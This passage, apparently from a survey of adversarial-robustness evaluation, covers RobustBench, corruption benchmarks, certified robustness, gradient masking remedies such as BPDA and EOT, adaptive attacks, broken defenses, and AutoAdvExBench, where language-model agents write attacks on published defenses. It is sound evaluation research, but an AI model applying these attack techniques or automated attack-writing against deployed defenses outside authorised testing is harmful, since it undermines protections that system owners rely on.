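The four attacks run one after another, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this with 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which the model classifies 46 correctly before any attack. The first attack, APGD with cross-entropy, causes it to misclassify 19 of the 46. APGD with the DLR loss then runs on the remaining 27 and causes one more error, which leaves 26 of 50, or 52%, correctly classified. A plain PGD attack on the same images left 58%.

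Each leaderboard row gives the model's clean accuracy, its AutoAttack score, its lowest score from any valid attack, its architecture, and whether its developers used extra training data, which gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. The project's records can also include the robust accuracy reported in the original paper. For one model, the paper reported 58%, but the AutoAttack score was 53.42%.

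Small differences in rank deserve little weight. The library's example command for ImageNet uses 5,000 test images, and the top two ImageNet models score 59.68% and 59.56%, which would be a difference of six images. Image preparation can also affect the ranking. In May 2022, the maintainers found they had been resizing and cropping corrupted ImageNet pictures that were already the right size, and fixing this swapped the top two models on that track.

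The library also serves as a test set for attacks. A researcher can load any of its models in two lines of code, and so is no longer limited to testing a new attack on one or two commonly used networks.

### Which models RobustBench excludes, and why

RobustBench admits a model only if it has useful input gradients, makes deterministic predictions and runs no optimization loop at prediction time. Croce and colleagues adopted these restrictions because defenses that violate them often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

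The rule about gradients excludes defenses such as one that rounds every pixel value down to a multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. Changing a value from 100 to 101 then has no effect, since both become 96. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though a change from 111 to 112 would still alter the rounded value. An attacker could switch to an attack that needs no gradients, but such attacks are usually weaker. The attacker could also replace the rounding step with a smooth function when computing the gradient, but this has to be worked out for each defense and is hard to turn into a standard test. Croce and colleagues add that they know of no competitive defense that relies only on zero gradients.

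When a model's predictions vary randomly, its robust accuracy depends on how many tries the attacker gets. A model that labels an altered picture correctly 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of labeling it correctly on all of 20 tries. Randomness also adds noise to the gradients and to the estimates that black-box attacks make from queries. Testers usually average the gradient over many runs, but Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is not always enough.

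The rule against optimization loops excludes defenses that solve an optimization problem for each image before classifying it, for instance by searching for a cleaned-up version of the image. A gradient-based attack on such a model has to differentiate through every step of the optimization, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, so testers usually write a special loss function for each defense.

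These rules exclude many defenses that adapt to each test picture, because they run an optimization loop. They also exclude most purification with diffusion models, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it step by step, because the process is usually random. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and they said they would relax the rules if a reliable standard test for such defenses appeared. All three rules were still in place in May 2026. The caution looks justified for diffusion purification. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the testing literature, reports that Kassis and colleagues found the robustness of these defenses collapsed once testers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

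The exclusions limit what one can conclude from the rankings. Nearly all of the best ℓp entries have used some form of adversarial training, but this result covers only models that AutoAttack can test. The leaderboard gives no evidence about how well an excluded defense works.

### Flags and adaptive evaluations

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for a model that meets all the restrictions. Croce and colleagues found a warning sign of this when they tested a model by Xiao and colleagues. The gradient-free Square Attack lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. White-box attacks should normally do at least as well as black-box ones, so this suggests that the gradients are misleading. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, the model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, compared with the 52.4%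 that Xiao and colleagues had reported.

AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks (20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set). It also warns if a model appears to break one of the restrictions. In the 2021 version of the paper, the model by Xiao and colleagues was the only entry flagged as potentially unreliable. The flag can catch only cases where Square Attack does well, so it misses a defense that stops all four attacks equally.

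The maintainers therefore also accept adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defense. Anyone who gets a lower valid score for a model can submit it through a form, and the leaderboard then shows it as the best known robust accuracy. This also gives researchers less reason to tune a defense to AutoAttack, which is public and has fixed settings. The corrections were tiny for the leading models of 2021. Combining AutoAttack with another attack lowered one of their scores from 66.58% to 66.56%.

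RobustBench's maintainers became somewhat more cautious about what a fixed test can do. In 2020 they wrote on the project's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, that a benchmark can estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if it restricts the models it considers. In the later package description, they wrote "mostly without adaptive attacks". In the paper, they thank reviewers for helping make their discussion of fixed tests and adaptive attacks more balanced.

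They have also promised to replace AutoAttack if another standardized attack with no settings to tune consistently beats it with similar compute. Finding such an attack requires a benchmark for attacks, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes one, AttackBench. It gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes and scores how close the attack comes to the smallest change that fools each model. It ranks the attacks by their average score over a varied set of models.

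RobustBench remains the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness, with AutoAttack as its standard tool, according to Habibi and colleagues (2026). But the project has slowed. The newest models in its May 2026 tables are from 2024. As of the end of August 2025, the last code change recorded by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, was in March 2025.

### Common corruptions and difficult natural images

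Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019. They damaged the ImageNet validation images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Every model is tested on the same 75 damaged versions of the dataset, so its score is a plain test accuracy. Because the benchmark has no attacker, it involves no search for the worst case and needs no bound on how much an image may change.

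To score a model, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up its error rates over the five levels of each kind of damage, divided each sum by AlexNet's, and averaged the ratios. RobustBench reports average accuracy instead. On its ImageNet track, AlexNet gets 21.12% and an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used later network, gets 39.48%, so the ResNet-50 makes roughly 77% as many errors as AlexNet. The best listed model gets 67.55%.

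Adversarial training helps on some of these tests and hurts on others. Croce and colleagues tried four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three models trained for ℓ∞ robustness got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Ford and colleagues had noticed this problem with fog in 2019. Across all corruption types on CIFAR-10, the ordinary model averages 73.46%, a much larger model trained for ℓ∞ robustness averages 82.82%, and a version of that larger model trained for ℓ2 robustness averages 88.23%. On ImageNet, the one ℓ∞-trained model on the corruption track scores 36.09%, below the ordinary ResNet-50. Users therefore can't tell from a good rank on an ℓ∞ track how well a model will handle bad weather or a bad camera.

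Because the damage in ImageNet-C is public and fixed, developers can also overfit to it. In 2022 the maintainers added a companion test, ImageNet-3DCC, with 12 kinds of damage that are more realistic. Several use the geometry of the scene, so fog, for example, is thicker over distant objects. The leaderboard still sorts models by their ImageNet-C scores, and none of the ImageNet entries on this track is newer than 2022.

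ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 natural photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues selected pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong and called them natural adversarial examples, although they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here because nobody altered them. The score is again plain test accuracy. A ResNet-50 scores close to zero because of how the pictures were chosen, so its score is a poor measure of how often it fails in ordinary use. Researchers now use ImageNet-A mostly to test large general-purpose vision models. In 2021, OpenAI reported 77.1% for its model CLIP, which had no special defense against attacks, compared with 2.7% for a ResNet-101.

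### Unrestricted and unforeseen attacks

A real attacker has no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ budget, so Tom Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in 2018 with no norm limit. A model only had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image, as long as human judges agreed on what it showed. The model could decline to answer when unsure, but a single confident mistake would count as a failure of the defense.

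An unrestricted contest removes the arbitrary budget, but people must check the pictures, so nobody can easily rerun the test on a new model. The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* therefore began with an automatic warm-up. It tested each model on 1,000 pictures altered under an ℓ∞ budget, 1,000 that an attacker had shifted or rotated, and 100 altered under an ℓ2 budget by an attack that uses only the model's final answers. The score was accuracy on the 80% of pictures about which the model was most confident. The project's public code still describes the contest as accepting defenses for the warm-up, but the contest is now mainly useful as a design for a stricter test.

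Other benchmarks also use automatic attacks, but ones that the model's developers did not train against. ImageNet-UA, by Kaufmann and colleagues, introduced 18 new attacks for this purpose. Some warp the image or add snow, and the attacker adjusts each change to cause the most errors. A model's main score is its average accuracy over a core set of these attacks.

MultiRobustBench (Dai et al., 2023) instead tests models against many attacks at many strengths and reports both average and worst-case performance. According to Talluri, it covers 16 models and nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 settings per model. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their averages had improved. This result depends heavily on the greatest strength tested, because any classifier will fail if an image is changed enough. Researchers still use tests of this kind to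 check whether a defense generalizes, but none has replaced the ℓp leaderboards.

### Certified robustness

A model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and its certified accuracy is a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the prediction.

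For a linear classifier, the proof is easy. In the example from the previous section, the best ℓ∞ attack lowered the "cat" score by 0.96, so a picture that starts with a score of 1.2 is safe from every permitted change. For a deep network, a verifier can start with the range of every pixel value, compute the lowest and highest results that each layer could produce, and issue a certificate if the correct class must still have the highest score at the end.

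These ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two values inside the network are always equal and can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but a verifier that uses only the separate ranges computes a range of −2 to 2 for it. This extra width accumulates over many layers, and the verifier fails to certify images that are in fact robust. Better verifiers track how values depend on each other, which takes more computation. Developers can also train a network so that the bounds stay tight.

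Entries on robust-ml show that the bounds from attacks and certificates can be close on small problems. For one MNIST network with ε = 0.1, accuracy is 96.42% under attack and certified accuracy is 96.37%, so the true robust accuracy is known to within 0.05 points. For a network trained by the same method and tested on 1,000 images of clothing, the figures are 73.4% and 69.3%. The difference is 41 images that the attack failed to get misclassified but the verifier could not prove robust.

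Randomized smoothing scales to much larger networks, and Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave it its usual form in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

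can alter the answer. This is the expression that Ford and colleagues used for the distance from a picture to a linear classifier's nearest error, with p as the share of noisy copies that the model gets right. In effect, the certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier is at least as robust as a linear classifier with the same error rate under noise.

With σ = 0.25, certifying RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires a vote share of about 97.7%. The method is much weaker for ℓ∞. Covering the full CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which takes a vote share of 99.975% even with σ = 0.5, and more noise makes the images harder to classify. Testers cannot measure the vote share p exactly, so they use a cautious estimate from a large sample of noisy copies, which leaves the guarantee with a small, known chance of being wrong.

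Randomized smoothing conflicts with RobustBench's rule that predictions must be deterministic, but Croce and colleagues name it as an exception to their view that randomized defenses seldom add real robustness. RobustBench accepts certified models that meet its other rules and scores them by testing them with attacks, as it does every other model. For measures of certified accuracy, Croce and colleagues refer readers to the research on verification.

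The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested verifiers every year since 2020. Teams submit verifiers, and the organizers run them on a set of networks, each with a property to check, such as "no change within this budget alters the label". A verifier must prove the property or produce a counterexample within a time limit. It earns points for each correct answer and loses far more for a wrong one. The scores rank verifiers and do not measure any classifier's accuracy. Many of the networks are small by current standards, and some do not process images.

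The penalty for wrong answers is justified because a bug in a verifier can lead it to issue a false certificate. Talluri reports that SoundnessBench, a test by He and colleagues, exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Its networks contain deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any verifier that claims a proof for one of those cases must be wrong.

The table sets these benchmarks side by side.

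| Benchmark | Allowed change | Score | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST challenge | ℓ∞, 0.3 | One network's accuracy on submitted pictures | Upper bound |
| CIFAR-10 challenge | ℓ∞, 8/255 | One network's accuracy on submitted pictures | Upper bound |
| NIPS 2017 competition | ℓ∞, varying budgets | Correct answers added up over all attacks | Average over attacks, so a loose upper bound |
| robust-ml | Set by each defense | Accuracy claimed by the inventors | Upper bound, or lower bound if certified |
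| ARES | ℓ∞ or ℓ2, a range of budgets | Curve of accuracy against budget | Upper bound at each budget |
| RobustBench, ℓp tracks | ℓ∞ 8/255 or 4/255; ℓ2 0.5 | Accuracy under AutoAttack or a stronger valid attack | Upper bound |
| ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC | Fixed damage at set severities | Average accuracy | Plain test accuracy |
| ImageNet-A | None; difficult natural photographs | Accuracy | Plain test accuracy |
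| Unrestricted challenge, full contest | Any picture whose content is clear to people | Whether anyone finds a confident mistake | One mistake refutes the defense |
| ImageNet-UA | 18 attacks with their own limits | Average accuracy over a core set | Upper bound on the average |
| MultiRobustBench | Nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths | Average and worst-case performance | Upper bound |
| Randomized smoothing | Usually ℓ2, any chosen radius | Certified accuracy | Lower bound, with a small known chance of error |
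| VNN-COMP | Set by each test case | Points for correct proofs and counterexamples | Ranks verifiers; no classifier accuracy |

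## Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defense can score well on a benchmark and still be weak. Most attacks use gradients to find adversarial examples, and a defense can make its gradients useless to an attacker without removing any of those examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. A simple case is the saturated softmax described earlier, which leaves PGD with a gradient of zero.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, for gradient masking. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, under each defense's original threat model. They sorted the masked gradients into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding ones, which need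 different remedies.

### Shattered gradients: a worked example

A gradient is shattered when it is wrong or doesn't exist, either because of numerical errors or because some step in the defense has no usable slope. The defense from the previous section that rounds every pixel value down to a multiple of 16 has such a step. The rounding leaves 16 levels, so a graph of the rounded value against the original is a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps.

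The attacker computes the gradient for an original pixel value by multiplying the gradient for the rounded value by the slope of the rounding function. That slope is zero, so the gradient for the original value is zero too. PGD moves each value by the sign of its gradient, which is also zero, so the image stays at its random starting point no matter how many steps the attacker runs. The resulting "robust accuracy" is the accuracy under one random change.

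The rounding hardly limits the attacker, though. With a budget of 8, the attacker can lower a value of 100 to 92, which rounds to 80 instead of 96, or raise a value of 104 to 112, which stays at 112 instead of rounding to 96. Apart from values near 0 and 255, every value can cross exactly one jump, and crossing it changes what the classifier receives by 16, twice the budget. For about half the values, the jump is in the direction the attacker wants. In the linear classifier from the first section, half the values now move by 16, where all of them used to move by 8, so the largest possible shift in the score is on average the same as with no defense.

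Athalye and colleagues' remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defense as it is on the forward pass, with the real rounding, but computes the gradient as if the troublesome step were a similar function with a usable slope. Rounding changes each value only a little, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. If g is the rounding step, then

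$$\nabla_x L(g(x),\,y) \approx \nabla_u L(u,\,y)\,\big|_{\,u=g(x)}$$

The attacker takes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the original one. Suppose the gradient points toward lowering a pixel value of 100, and PGD takes steps of 2. The value goes to 98, 96 and then 94, while the classifier receives 96, 96 and then 80. The first two steps have no effect on the prediction, but the stand-in gradient keeps lowering the value until the rounded value changes. Because the stand-in gradient is only approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack on an ordinary network. Athalye and colleagues used the identity to break bit-depth reduction, a published defense that rounds pixel values similarly.

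The attack has to keep the real rounding in the forward pass. If it left the rounding out, it might change a value from 100 to 108, and the rounding would then erase that change. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes failed completely against one of the ICLR defenses and was many times less effective against another.

The identity is also a poor stand-in for a step whose output looks nothing like its input. One of the ICLR defenses turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. The attackers replaced the sudden switch from zero to one with a gradual ramp.

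### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses resize the image at random, add noise to it or switch off random parts of the network. The gradient then differs from run to run, and a step that raises the loss for one random draw may lower it for the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws r₁, …, rₙ of the defense's randomness:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),\,y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),\,y)$$

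The random error in this average shrinks with the square root of n, so averaging 100 draws leaves about a tenth of the error of a single draw. The number of draws an attack needs depends on the defense. Athalye and colleagues found that ten were enough for a defense that randomly switched off neurons. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a defense that stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, and found that using more than 100 draws did not consistently improve the attack.

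An attack on a randomized defense should draw fresh randomness at every step. One ICLR defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers tested it against a small, fixed set of random patterns and dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". But an attacker can sample the patterns without trying them all. Athalye and colleagues found that the developers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set. Their own attack, which drew fresh patterns at each step, reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

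### Vanishing and exploding gradients

When a defense runs an image through a network many times before classifying it, the attacker has to multiply the derivatives of all the passes to compute the gradient. If each pass halves the gradient, 100 passes shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰. If each pass multiplies it by 1.5, 100 passes increase it by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. Defenses that "clean" the image in a loop often have this problem.

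Athalye and colleagues' general solution is to avoid differentiating through the loop. If g is the cleaning process and f is the classifier, the attacker looks for a function h that is easy to differentiate and whose outputs g does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker can then search over z using gradients of f(h(z)), which does not involve the loop. For example, if the defense replaces each picture with the closest one that an image generator can produce, the attacker can search among the generator's pictures.

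This attack works perfectly only if the cleaning process does too. In one defense of this kind, the cleaning process slightly changed even images that came straight from the generator, which was enough to make the attack fail. The researchers switched to BPDA and succeeded on only 45% of images. This was the only defense they broke just partially, and an imperfection in the defense, not the principle behind it, limited their success.

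Attackers can also change the loss, as Croce and Hein did with the DLR loss for saturated softmax outputs, or attack a surrogate model, which is a copy of the defense without the part that hinders the attack. Zhang and colleagues examined a defense that makes predictions at several layers of the network and combines them with a rule that subtracts maximum scores, sorts the results and keeps the third-highest score for each class. They replaced this rule with a plain average, prepared adversarial images on the simplified model and tested them on the real one. Accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images fell to 32.6%, compared with 54.0% when they ran PGD directly on the real model. Replacing the rule in both the forward and backward passes worked well here, although this approach had failed for Athalye and colleagues.

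### How an adaptive evaluation proceeds

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defense works and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then patch the defense, they need a new adaptive attack to test it.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of developers who tested their new defenses against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Yet when they attacked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, they substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without changing it to fit the new one.

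An adaptive evaluation starts from the defense's stated threat model. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the model. Fresh random noise qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to the model's outputs does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Carlini and colleagues also object to claims that depend on tightly limiting the attacker's computation, since few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

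The evaluator then reads the paper and the code, looking for reasons existing attacks might fail even though adversarial examples exist. Tramèr and colleagues found the code more useful than the developers' explanations. They recommend starting with the simplest attack that could work, usually gradient descent through the whole defense, and adding complications only when it fails. If a defense has many components, attacking the one or two that matter may be easier than attacking all of them.

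Choosing the loss is often the hardest part of designing an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can end at an image that doesn't fool the defense. For example, one of the thirteen defenses rejected an image as adversarial if adding random noise changed the logits too much in favour of another class. PGD produces images that the model misclassifies with unusually high confidence, and that confidence drops when noise is added. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction back. The detector could catch both kinds of image because neither resembles an ordinary one.

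The attackers therefore took an ordinary picture x_t from another class and searched for an altered image x′ with the same logits z:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% in a version that used ten sources of noise. When the attackers also averaged over the noise with EOT, the detector caught none. The defense's developers had tried EOT with the ordinary PGD loss, but their attack had mostly failed.

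After choosing a loss, the evaluator picks a search method, runs it, studies the failures and revises the attack. If the defense includes adversarial training, the developers should also train against the improved attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses combining adversarial training with another technique were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to find the adversarial examples.

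Attacks can also have bugs, as in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report. They ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's output, so the total change could be ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, found the mistake. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk and checked them with a separate program. The defense's accuracy still dropped to about 11% on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.8% under AutoAttack.

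### Signs that an attack is too weak

When an attack fails, the evaluator has to work out whether the model is robust or the attack is bad. One way to find out is to plot the loss around an image. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a defense by Xiao and colleagues that AutoAttack had flagged. The defense keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Even for changes of at most 0.1% of the pixel range, the loss jumped repeatedly from one flat stretch to another. A gradient describes only the stretch where it is computed, so it can't be used to predict the loss beyond the next jump. When the researchers averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step of the attack, they reduced one network's accuracy from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

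The defense Zhang and colleagues tested had a similarly spiky loss surface. The surface became much smoother when they held the randomness fixed, so they knew the randomness was a large part of the problem and that averaging should help.

Other tests rely on facts that must hold for any model if the attack is working properly:

- **More steps.** Doubling the number of steps should make no difference once the attack has converged. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks at 8/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but some defenses have needed a million.
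- **A larger budget.** Accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows, and an attack with no limit should always succeed, if only by turning the picture into one of another class. One of the thirteen defenses kept some accuracy on MNIST even with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same grey.
- **Black-box against white-box.** A black-box attack that does better is a warning sign, as with AutoAttack's flag. For one ICLR defense, images prepared on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
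- **One step against many.** If FGSM beats PGD, then PGD is probably stuck.
- **Random search.** A hundred thousand random changes shouldn't turn up an adversarial example that a gradient attack missed.
- **Fixed randomness.** If an attack on a randomized defense still fails after the evaluator fixes the random draw, something other than the randomness is stopping it.

These tests can expose a weak attack, but an attack that passes them may still be too weak. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. They say some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy every item.

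Gradients that look meaningful to a person are not good evidence of robustness either. When Fort and his co-author ran an unlimited attack on their defense, starting from a blank image, it produced recognizable features of the target class. Many robust models behave this way, but Zhang and colleagues' attack showed that a model can have such gradients and very little robustness.

### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

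A more direct test is to give the attack a model that certainly has adversarial examples and see whether it finds them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) builds such a model from the defense itself, keeping every layer except the last so that anything in those layers that interferes with the gradients remains.

For each test image, they generate many slightly altered copies well inside the budget and at least one at its edge. They then train a new last layer to give the inner copies one label and the edge copies another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge copy is a known adversarial example for the original image. If it can't, they skip the image. They also rescale the layer's weights so that its logits cover the same range as before, since unusually large or small logits can by themselves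 make an attack fail.

The evaluator now runs the original attack on the modified model and counts how often it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. As a control, they run a random search with about as many queries. If random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative, and the evaluator can make it harder by using more inner copies or by moving the decision boundary closer to the edge copies.

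They applied the test to thirteen published defenses for which they had both a flawed original evaluation and a stronger attack. The test flagged eleven of the original evaluations. For a defense by Sarkar and colleagues, which nobody had broken, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time because a bug in the evaluation code let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed the bug and raised the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test with a perfect score, and the defense's accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

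The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack pushed images away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't expose this flaw because the modified model always starts with the right answer. In the other, random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test any harder. Four of the stronger attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken the defenses they targeted, which suggests that still better attacks exist.

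Zimmermann and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on a defense's developers, so that a defense counts as not robust until they present a convincing evaluation. Critics have usually had to produce adversarial examples for a defense, but a mathematician can reject a faulty proof without proving the theorem false. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise consider a failed test reason enough to disregard a claim of robustness, even though it doesn't prove that the defense is weak. The test takes little work compared with designing a new attack, and it would have caught the problem with Fort's defense, whose original evaluation found the planted examples only 60% of the time.

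### Why one fixed attack is not enough

An adaptive attack is designed after the defense and depends on its details, so a standard adaptive attack prepared in advance is close to a contradiction, though developers would find one easier to run. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They grouped the methods they used into six recurring themes, such as attacking the whole defense at once or changing the objective. No theme applied to more than seven of the thirteen defenses, and some of the remedies conflict. A surrogate model helped against one defense and was useless against another, and gradients taken from a jagged loss surface can be worse than no gradients.

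The same paper gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses with tools that other researchers had already published, and Zhang and colleagues needed no new technique either. The hard part was choosing tools and adapting them to the defense. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a person in vision research usually writes some code for the particular defense, and that code then breaks it. A fixed program can't write that code, but a language model might be able to, by reading the defense's source, trying an attack and looking at the result.

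### Can language models write the attacks?

Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure this. They started with 612,495 papers and used a simple text classifier to pick out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. The language model GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose defenses. The researchers then selected by hand 211 diverse defenses with public code. They took only a few of the many variants of adversarial training, since an attack that works on one would probably work on the others. Most of the code no longer ran, often because it needed outdated software, and they were able to reproduce 46 papers. These gave 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defenses and some defenses have more than one implementation.

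The benchmark also includes 24 textbook versions of real defenses, which the creators of a Google self-study course rewrote to be short and easy to analyze. For each defense, an agent (a language model that can run code and edit files) receives the source code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. The agent can use any method. A program scores the result, counting a defense as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the original images.

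| Date | Agent | Textbook defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| July 2025 | Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The July figures come from the version Carlini and colleagues published at ICML 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke only slightly more textbook defenses than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but more than twice as many real ones, so results on textbook defenses were a poor guide to performance on research code.

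The March version shows where the agents got stuck. They worked in four stages: run the defense on an image, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend that to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 31 of the 51 real defenses got through the first stage, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the last. The largest loss was at the first stage, where the agent had to get the defense's code to run in the required form. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of a software library, because the models kept calling functions that it didn't have. Gradient masking caused many of the later failures. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples.

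A perfect score on this benchmark is probably impossible, because some of the defenses may work. A network like the one by Mądry and colleagues, with about 87% clean accuracy and 44% under AutoAttack, would count as unbroken even after a very good attack. The 37% therefore understates the share of breakable defenses that the agents broke. But some of the defenses already had published breaks, which the models may have seen in training. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, since giving an agent the attack paper hardly improved its results, but a more capable model might make better use of such a paper.

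The models behind these figures are now several generations old. In March 2026, the benchmark's public log of attack attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed only agents built on GPT-4o, o1, o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2025 scores are best read as a minimum for what agents can do today. In newer work on attacking language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents beat more than 30 existing methods by repeatedly proposing, testing and revising attack algorithms. It recommends such automated search as the minimum test for any new defense.

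## Defenses reported as robust and later broken

Researchers have broken published defenses for almost as long as others have proposed them. The best-documented cases date from 2016 to 2024 and involve more than forty defenses.

| Year | Defense | Earlier result | Result after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Defensive distillation | Attack succeeds in 0.45% of attempts on MNIST | 96.4% |
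| 2017 | Ten detectors of adversarial examples | One catches 98.5% of altered digits | Attackers can evade all ten |
| 2018 | Nine defenses from ICLR | All claimed to resist white-box attacks | Six broken completely, one partially |
| 2020 | Thirteen defenses from leading conferences | 50.0% robust accuracy for one of them | 0.16% for that one, large drops for the rest |
| 2022 | Nine defenses that adapt to each test image | More robust than a fixed model | No significant gain |
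| 2024 | Sabre | More accurate under attack than without one | 0% |
| 2024 | Ensemble everything everywhere | 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 10.9% |

In each case, the developers tested their defense with an attack that couldn't work against it and took the attack's failure as evidence of robustness. Some attacks failed because the defense distorted the gradients, others because they ignored part of the defense, and one because the evaluation code had a bug.

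### Defensive distillation

Distillation trains one network on ordinary labels, such as "7", and then trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, which for the same digit might be 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. Engineers normally use it to compress a large network into a small one. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used it as a defense, with two networks of the same size.

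During training, both networks divide their logits by a temperature T before the softmax. T is set back to 1 when the second network later classifies images. Papernot and colleagues tested the second network with an attack that changes a small number of pixels. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. They took this to mean that the model had become smoother, so small changes to an image affected its output less.

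Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained the tiny gradients more simply. If training divides the logits by 100, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The sum of the absolute values of an image's logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. With T back at 1, logits this large saturate the softmax, as in the earlier example where every logit was 100 times too big. The gradient then almost vanishes, even if the adversarial examples are as close as before.

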